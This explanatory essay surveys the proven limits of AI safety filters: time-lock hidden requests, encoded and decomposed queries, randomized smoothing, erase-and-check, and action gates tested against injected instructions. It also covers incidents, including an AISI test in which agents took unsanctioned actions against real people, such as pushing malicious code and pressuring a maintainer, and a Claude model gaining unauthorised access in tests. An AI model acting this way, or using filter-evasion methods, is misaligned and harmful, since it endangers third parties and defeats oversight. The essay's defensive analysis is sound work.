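Red-teamers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that people could write. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, whether it shows that a safeguard works or that no safeguard of a certain kind can. Researchers have produced both kinds of proof for filters. Each holds under stated conditions, and how much it matters for a real product depends mostly on whether the product meets them.

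### A filter with less computing power than its model

Companies want filters that cost much less to run than the models they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that its sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a long calculation. In 1996 Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a puzzle based on repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and picks a starting number r. To find the key, a recipient squares r, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to each new remainder until they have squared t times.

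For example, if n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. The sender can take a shortcut because she knows that 77 = 7 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, she can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors or skip the squarings. Extra computers don't help much either, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

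Ball and colleagues start with any model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. They construct an altered model and prompts that contain a locked harmful request. The altered model has enough time to unlock the request and answer it, but the filter doesn't. Because the filter can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, it has to pass both or block both. On innocent prompts, the altered model almost always behaves exactly like the original.

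The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. A large quantum computer would break puzzles based on repeated squaring, but newer puzzles use problems that may withstand quantum attacks. The proof also requires harmful requests to be rare among possible prompts, since otherwise users would trigger the hidden behaviour by accident.

This theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. In *Lecture 18*, notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain why Ball and colleagues set that case aside. A developer who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model, and one who didn't would have the same problem with the filter as with the model. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions in which attackers can defeat every filter that runs in polynomial time. That includes more or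 less any filter a company could run in practice. But in those versions the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that attackers can use.

### Why practical filters can still work

The theorem reported in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) shows that for every model there exists an altered version that a weaker prompt filter can't protect. It doesn't show that the models companies sell have been altered in this way. Gluch, who worked on the theorem and gave the lecture, says in the accompanying notes that the result does not mean an arbitrary deployed model is already open to jailbreaks. The article overstated the result by presenting it as true of any filter-based system and any future technology.

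In the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) make a good argument about outside bodies that have to filter models they can't inspect. Such a body needs a filter that works on all of these models, and a single counterexample shows that no such filter exists. They conclude that government auditors should have access to models' internals.

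They also argue that weaknesses that look contrived on paper have often turned out to be real. People had considered one flaw in Ethereum contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain) theoretical until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This warning is fair, but their comparison with models that behave differently when their input suggests they are in training is less convincing, because the hidden mode in those models doesn't solve cryptographic puzzles.

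The theorem also applies only to a prompt filter working alone. In the construction, the altered model answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter that recognises production steps for a toxin could still stop the answer. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read activations either, because the proof assumes that the filter can't see inside the model. Anthropic's 2026 system uses a probe, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, even though it takes little compute to run, but nobody has proved that such a system is safe.

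The theorem is still a reason to worry about ordinary prompt filters that are much smaller than the models they protect. Ball and colleagues point out that the newest and largest Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models such as GPT-5. A prompt that the larger model can interpret but the filter can't may get past the filter.

### When harm is hard to recognise

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if people can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. So they consider harm that appears only later, in the world, and that neither the model nor the filter has time to work out. They show that for any ordinary model there is a malicious one whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the ordinary model's.

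Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The result has little bearing on our toxin filter, because a chemist can recognise production steps. It matters more for long plans or complicated software, where even an expert may not see what will go wrong.

Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark (a statistical mark hidden in generated text) can survive a certain type of edit, then a hidden request can survive a filter that makes only edits of that type. A filter that can rewrite everything could remove the request, but it might also remove what an honest user wanted to ask.

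An earlier, simpler argument in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that receives only the model's answer. If the user and the model can use any code they like, every harmless-looking text might be an encoded harmful one. A filter that requires certainty must therefore permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes and that the filter has no other information about the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply to a filter that also receives the prompt.

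Rice's theorem of 1953 shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. The theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but much the same difficulty arises for virus scanners in practice. They are still worth running because they don't have to classify every possible program correctly.

### Harm assembled from permitted answers

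Glukhov and colleagues also argue that filters have a general limit that doesn't depend on codes or puzzles. As described earlier, users can divide a harmful task into harmless parts and combine the answers themselves. They compare this tactic to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person.

Even a model allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" could spell out any text, given enough questions. A developer could prevent this by approving every possible prompt and answer, and every combination of them, in advance. But the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and checking all the combinations could take an unreasonable amount of work.

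The practical danger depends on what the user already knows. Glukhov and colleagues note that someone who gets single letters from a model learns nothing, because she would need to know the whole text to put them in order. Similarly, someone who can split the production of a toxin into innocent-looking steps and combine the answers correctly may not need much help. The argument shows that a filter on individual answers can't guarantee that nobody learns something harmful, but not how much a novice would learn.

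To measure this, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose comparing how strongly someone believes the correct answer before and after questioning the model:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

If the probability she gives to the correct answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because she still doesn't know the answer.

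The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, using a language model as the questioner. On average, innocent-looking questions extracted more information than an established jailbreaking method and triggered the filter less often. Choosing the right option from a list is much easier than making a weapon, so the test shows that information leaks but not that the leak is dangerous.

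A system can limit total leakage, for example by sometimes returning an empty answer, with a probability that depends on how much the answer could reveal in the worst case. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such limit also makes the system less useful to honest users, as one would expect if honest and malicious users need the same information. In 2023 they recommended treating filtering as a security problem and relying more on access controls and user monitoring.

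### Randomised smoothing

Some guarantees are possible if the developer defines exactly which input changes they cover. Qu and colleagues found that tiny changes to pictures can make an image classifier mislabel almost all of them. Randomised smoothing can certify that no change below a certain size will alter the label of a particular picture.

The method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen and colleagues proved that this label stays the same for every change smaller than

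R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | The certified radius, which is the largest distance the guarantee covers. To measure the distance between two pictures, square the change in each colour value, add the squares and take the square root |
| σ | The standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, here on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| p_A | The probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label |
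| p_B | The probability that a noisy copy gets the second most common label |
| Φ⁻¹(p) | The point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left |

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over them, each changes by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.3 per cent of its range.

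An attacker can also concentrate the change, but turning even one black pixel white falls outside the certificate, because it changes three colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. Gluch's lecture notes give stickers on a stop sign and changes in lighting as examples of real alterations that exceed any plausible radius. The classifier may still label such images correctly, but the proof doesn't cover them.

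The developer also has to estimate p_A from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the common simplification of replacing p_B with 1 − p_A. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 99.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 2.0, so running the classifier a hundred times as often increases the radius by less than half. The developer could add more noise to extend the radius, but noise also hides details that the classifier needs.

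The guarantee is that the label is stable, not that it is right. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states this guarantee for pictures that the smoothed classifier already labels correctly, but the same mathematics applies to wrong labels. If a filter labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a prohibited picture as safe, it provably labels all nearby pictures as safe too.

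*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that, within these limits, the method made it possible to certify classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which other methods had been unable to do. The overview also mentions work on guarantees for other kinds of change, and several negative results about smoothing.

Gluch's notes describe another approach, by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2020, which lets the classifier abstain. It does so whenever it can find two classifiers that both fit all the training examples but disagree about the new input. Otherwise its answer must be right, however strange the input, provided that the family of classifiers it searches contains one that is always right. For requests about toxins, nobody can verify that condition, and a filter that abstains on everything unfamiliar would frustrate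 many honest users.

### Erase-and-check

Text has no equivalent of a slight change in an image's brightness, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) instead considers attacks that add a limited number of tokens to a harmful request.

Erase-and-check runs a filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker has added at most 20 tokens to the end of a request. The method removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20, so one of the versions it checks must be the original request. If the filter would have flagged the original, the method is certain to block the altered prompt. The proof works for any filter, even if nobody understands how the filter works.

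The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. These figures are for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| What the attacker may add | Versions the filter must check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20 tokens in one block, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, each placed anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens, each placed anywhere | About 700 billion billion |

This would be practical for a company with a small filter if the additions come at the end of the text. If they are scattered through the text, it is practical only when there are very few.

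Erasing words can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. Without its last four words, "How do I make this toxin safe to throw away?" becomes "How do I make this toxin", which a good filter should flag. Erasing more tokens strengthens the guarantee but also tends to produce more of these false positives.

The guarantee applies only to requests that the filter would have caught without the additions. If the filter misses 10 per cent of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check certifies detection of the other 90 per cent. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests or requests with 21 added tokens. Many jailbreaks rely on rewording, so the method protects against only some attacks.

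### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Smoothing and erase-and-check make no use of how the classifier works internally. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a model works makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest number from a short list.

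For such a small task, a computer can prove how accurate the model is by trying every list. With 64 possible numbers and four in each list, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Every extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64, so trying every list soon becomes impractical.

An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. Roughly, the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The computer can check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, then calculate how far the rest of the network could disturb the result. But it has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a shorter proof tends to guarantee a lower accuracy, even when the model's true accuracy is nearly perfect.

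The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, so proving a tight guarantee is a demanding test of an explanation. A false explanation can convince people, as the earlier section on interpretability showed, but it won't produce a short proof with a good bound. The main obstacle was the many small errors that had no pattern. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't capture how they cancel has to add them up as if they were all in the same direction.

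Later in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks trained on group operations, such as combining two ways of rearranging five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. That task has only 14,400 possible inputs (120 × 120), so the progress is more in method than in scale. These tasks also have exactly defined right answers, and a proof about a toxin filter would first need such a definition.

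### Rules for an agent's actions

Exact definitions are easier to find for actions than for text. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint from July, works out what a gate can guarantee when it checks an agent's actions before they happen. The example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

- It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.
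- It must not send any recipient more than a fixed amount in a day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

A gate can enforce the payment limit perfectly by keeping a running total for each recipient and day and blocking any transfer that would take the total over the limit. To enforce a withdrawal of permission, it only needs to record that the withdrawal happened. Both guarantees hold whatever the agent tries and whoever has manipulated it, as long as every action goes through the gate and the gate has a reliable clock.

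Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule in this way only if a violation always becomes visible at a definite moment and the gate can track the information needed to detect it. The rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" can't be enforced this way, because when the agent requests a payment, the gate can't yet determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, it can't reverse it, and if it blocks the payment, it may be stopping a legitimate one.

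Rules can also contain mistakes. For example, a set of rules might never block anything. Ray shows that no program can check every rule set for this problem if the rules are written in a sufficiently expressive language, but that a program can do so in a more limited language that covers spending limits, quotas and withdrawn permissions. Developers who want rules that a computer can check should therefore keep the language simple.

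### Calibrating a judge that makes mistakes

The rule about personal information is different, because someone has to decide whether an email contains any. A classifier can make that decision, but then the guarantee becomes statistical. Ray uses conformal calibration. A developer who wants to miss at most a share δ of future violations collects n known ones, scores them with the classifier, and sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × δ, rounded down.

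With 19 known violations and δ = 5 per cent, the position is 1, so the gate blocks anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring violation. If a new violation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 19, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below them all. With only 18 violations, the position rounds down to 0, and the gate blocks everything. For a task with 20 actions, Ray's simplest method divides δ by 20, so the developer needs at least 399 known violations to avoid blocking everything.

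This problem occurred in Ray's own tests, which used 97 ordinary tasks and 35 injected instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. An attacker plants injected instructions in a document or message for the agent to read. At a 5 per cent target, the method made all 23 classifiers block everything. At 10 per cent, one of them, Gemma 2 9B, missed about 1 per cent of the violations but blocked 78 per cent of the permitted tasks.

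The calibration also assumes that future violations resemble the known ones. An attacker who can change the text the classifier reads breaks this assumption. If such changes raise the miss rate by at most 1 percentage point per action, a 5 per cent limit on a task with 20 actions rises to 25 per cent. In Ray's experiment, a short misleading addition raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 points for 8 of 11 classifiers, enough to make the limit meaningless. The addition didn't affect the payment limit, because that rule doesn't depend on a classifier.

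### Llama Guard on injected instructions

Ray also tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a later version of the Llama Guard classifier described earlier.

| Test | Violations flagged | Permitted items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A curated set of 60 agent actions | 85% | 9% |
| AgentDojo instructions | 54% | 10% |

Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful kinds of content covers only part of what an agent must not do. An instruction to forward a file is harmless if it comes from the user, but may be theft if it comes from a web page the agent read.

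The second result is based on 35 injected instructions, so the true rate for similar ones could be from about 38 to 70 per cent. Llama Guard was also given each instruction without the conversation or its source, whereas a gate in a real product could provide more context. Another of Ray's tests used 123 pairs of actions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted source. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored the other 108 as ties. Information about the source can therefore help a great deal, but only if the model can use it.

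A classifier's error rates still don't determine how well a gate will work, because an agent may try something else after the gate blocks it. Ray ran an agent on 949 tasks in which attackers had planted instructions. Without a gate, 4.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The strictest gate reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but it also blocked 78 per cent of the agent's actions and lowered the share of tasks completed from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the same gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was running. A developer therefore has to test the agent and the gate together.

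### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. Ray regards existing tools that enforce rules on agents as early examples of this approach.

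For the payment limit, all three parts are simple. The world model is a record of transfers, the specification is a maximum total, and the verifier only has to check addition. Harm to people is much harder to specify. A complete definition would have to cover deception, unfair treatment and slow damage to health, and people disagree about many of these. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who worked on the filtering theorem with Ball, told Quanta Magazine that human values "seem to be a moving target".

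The world model may be an even bigger problem. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof is always about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to describe with the accuracy a guarantee would need. To prove that a new molecule won't hurt anyone, for example, a verifier would need a reliable model of the human body. If that model is wrong, the molecule could still kill people even though the proof contains no errors.

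The proponents accept that nobody can yet write down everything people care about, but they argue that useful guarantees don't require it. A developer can choose a narrow task and a cautious specification, one that forbids more than necessary to be sure of excluding the harm. The world model can include uncertainty, so that the verifier proves a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. They also expect AI systems to help write the models and proofs, which people or simple programs could then check.

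This is a strong reply for machines with limited powers. Suppose a laboratory machine is meant to make only the DNA sequences on an approved list. An engineer could prove, without defining harm, that its software never accepts any other sequence. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, but that is a much smaller question than whether everything a powerful AI system might do is safe.

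The reply is weaker for a general assistant used by millions of people. A cautious specification might permit only approved answers, which would turn the assistant into the lookup table that Glukhov and colleagues describe. A looser specification would need a definition of harmful help, and any classifier used in place of that definition would make mistakes.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a possible way around this, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and that could monitor systems that do act. Ball and colleagues object that such a guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it watches, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They ask why developers who had a trustworthy AI that capable would run the untrusted one. One answer is that people want systems that carry out tasks, and a Scientist AI is designed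 not to. But running it on every action could cost about as much as running the agent, whereas companies now keep their filters cheap by making them much weaker than the models they guard.

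## What happens when a filter is absent or its warning is not acted on

Ray's payment limit holds only if every payment goes through the gate. Any filter's measured performance has the same condition, because it describes only the traffic that the filter screens. If c is the share of harmful requests that a filter screens and m is its miss rate on those, then

share of harmful requests that get past or around the filter = (1 − c) + c × m

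Suppose a toxin filter misses 1 per cent of the harmful requests it screens, but 10 per cent of harmful requests arrive through an older interface where it doesn't run. Then 10.9 per cent of harmful requests get through. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1 per cent lowers this only to 10.1 per cent, while keeping the miss rate at 1 per cent and extending the filter to 99 per cent of harmful requests lowers it to 2 per cent. Coverage can also fall without any change by the developer, because people who want a toxin will look for the unscreened interface.

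### Traffic that no filter screens

The largest gap is in open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but the user decides whether to run it. The developer also can't see requests, close accounts or take back downloaded copies. Companies that build products on these models can add filters such as Llama Guard, which protect the public from misuse of those products but not from people who run the model on their own hardware.

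Other gaps are deliberate. Claude Mythos 5 and other versions for trusted users have lighter safeguards, so protection depends largely on vetting those users.

Developers' staff also use models before release, sometimes with different safeguards from the public's. OpenAI describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways that the company's evaluations had missed. Because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, the company could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access.

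### The UK tests with classifiers off

Evaluators sometimes switch filters off to find out what a model could do for someone who bypassed the filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test in July 2026. The institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

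| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

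These results don't show how well the classifiers work, because the classifiers weren't running. They might have blocked some of the actions, since a cyber classifier should recognise an attempt to write malicious code. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on, preferably in a closed imitation of the internet.

The results also don't reliably show how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also went too far in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake doesn't explain all of the behavior.

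With no classifiers running, people provided most of the protection. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the team found it through general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the evaluation. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen and tightening limits on internet access.

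### What a flag can trigger

Even a filter that covers all the traffic and scores it correctly prevents nothing unless its flags lead to a useful response. Responses differ in what they can prevent and in the consequences of a mistake.

| Response | What it can do | Cost if the flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Withholds that answer | The user has to rephrase |
| Warn the user or suggest a helpline | Keeps the conversation open | Slight annoyance |
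| Alert a human reviewer | Adds context and judgement | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Close the account | Ends access through that account | The user loses the service, at least until an appeal |
| Tell a parent or chosen contact | Involves someone who knows the user | Someone learns a private matter without good reason |
| Notify the police | Can lead to action in person | The police investigate someone harmless |

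OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company combines these responses in cases involving violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account, or pass the case to investigators. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban.

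Human review is expensive for a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 were flagged each week, reviewers would have more than 90,000 accounts to examine. Companies therefore have to decide which flags a person should review, and that decision can matter as much as the classifier's accuracy.

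### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50 per cent and 23 with scores above 90. It alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that the systems never stopped a conversation. It also alleges that the last photograph he sent, which showed preparations for suicide, scored 0 per cent for self-harm.

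If these allegations are true, the classifier missed the photograph but flagged the messages. It would have raised 23 flags even at a threshold of 90 per cent, so the lack of a response was a bigger problem than where the threshold was set.

A monitor that tracked the number of flags per week would have shown the escalation, but one that tracked the flagged share of his messages might not have. According to the lawyers, his use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, roughly as fast as the number of flags, so the flagged share may have changed little.

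OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) also says that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The two sides' counts could both be correct, but neither shows what the rest of the conversations contained or how they affected him, which the court would have to examine.

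ChatGPT should not necessarily have ended the conversations, since refusing to discuss suicide can itself do harm. A system can keep talking to a person while withholding dangerous information and bringing in someone who can help. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for users who were planning to harm others, and said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the lawsuit, and says parents may now receive a notice if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. When Adam Raine died, OpenAI therefore seems to have had few ways to bring a self-harm flag to a person's attention.

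OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the family sued, acknowledges two general weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards. The first is that they work less reliably in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" there. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules. The second is that the filters have let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Neither admission is a finding about this case.

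The family's lawyers cite test results that fit the first admission. They say GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5 per cent when the company tested it over several turns. As in Cisco's comparison, different requests in the two tests may explain part of the gap.

Even if the safeguards did not weaken, heavy users would face more failures because they receive more answers. The complaint mentions days with more than 650 messages.

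OpenAI has since worked on this weakness. In February 2026 it reported new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges over time.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

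According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its standard for contacting the police. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account.

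The plaintiffs dispute what happened during the review. They claim that two employees considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The province alleges that the company's leadership then declined to contact them, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. It argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. If the judge dismisses the lawsuits, the court may never decide what the reviewers recommended.

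OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, so a case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds for violence.

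O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. She also wrote that the company had begun refining those criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of the work came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught the case by re-examining accounts it had closed under the old criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention doing this in her letter. A company that changes its criteria could routinely apply the new ones to old cases, at least the most serious.

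OpenAI's later standard implies that its threshold for contacting the police was too high in this case. One case can't show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying and what their users went on to do. If 1,000 accounts a year looked like this one and one of them belonged to a future attacker, referring them all would mean 999 police inquiries into people who would not have attacked anyone. Some governments might accept that to prevent eight deaths, if the police could act on the warning. Without data on how many accounts looked this worrying and what their users later did, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether its new criteria strike a better balance.

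The second account also shows the limits of a ban, since reviewers may lose the history that made the first account alarming.

### An espionage campaign detected after it had begun

Monitoring has sometimes led to a much stronger response. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that in mid-September it had discovered a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers.

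By then the attackers had succeeded against a small number of their targets, so Anthropic's monitoring interrupted the campaign but did not prevent all the harm. How much further harm it prevented is unclear, because the attackers may have continued with other tools. The account is also Anthropic's own, and a company can't tell from the campaigns it detects how many others it misses.

### Records that would connect filters to harm

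The June 2025 flag was a success by the usual measures of a classifier, because the system detected the account and a person confirmed the violation. To find out whether safeguards reduce harm, outsiders would need to know what happens both after a flag and in cases where none is raised.

Incident reports are the most common record of these failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some, and AISI's report is particularly useful because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong. Anthropic also gave both numbers after reviewing its cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found three in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one in 47,000, but because these were tests, the figure isn't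 an estimate of how often customers' agents do this.

Developers could also audit unflagged traffic to find harmful exchanges that their filters missed. A simple random sample is usually a poor way to find them because they are so rare. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, if the filter missed all 100, a random sample of 100,000 unflagged exchanges would still have about a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. Auditors would learn more by reading a larger share of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold, or that a slower, stronger model rated as suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest. If they record each exchange's chance of being sampled, they can correct for the uneven selection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish regular audits of this kind for its chat services.

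The time from a flag to a response also matters, but it needs to be read alongside the time from the first harmful act to the flag. AISI stopped its runs about an hour after the alert, but up to three days had passed before the alert. A company that reported only the time from flag to response would look much faster than it was. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that justifies a ban. Its description of the process gives no figures for how long reviews take, and an average would hide the slowest ones.

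Appeals provide some evidence about false positives. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts, 500 users appeal, and 100 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 1 per cent of the bans were mistaken. The true share could be higher, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. It is probably lower than the 20 per cent success rate among appeals, because users who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Anthropic has published totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. OpenAI's description of its appeals process gives no totals.

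The most useful record of police referrals would be how many a company makes and what the police find. O’Leary's letter commits OpenAI to working with Canada on transparency about its referrals, but gives no numbers.

Courts and regulators may force companies to release some of these records. OpenAI has tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages to ChatGPT sealed, and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports a ruling against it. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy office asked the company about its policies and the attacker's interactions with its products. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI did not comply. The office ordered it in September to produce the information, and OpenAI is now challenging that order in the province's Supreme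 Court.
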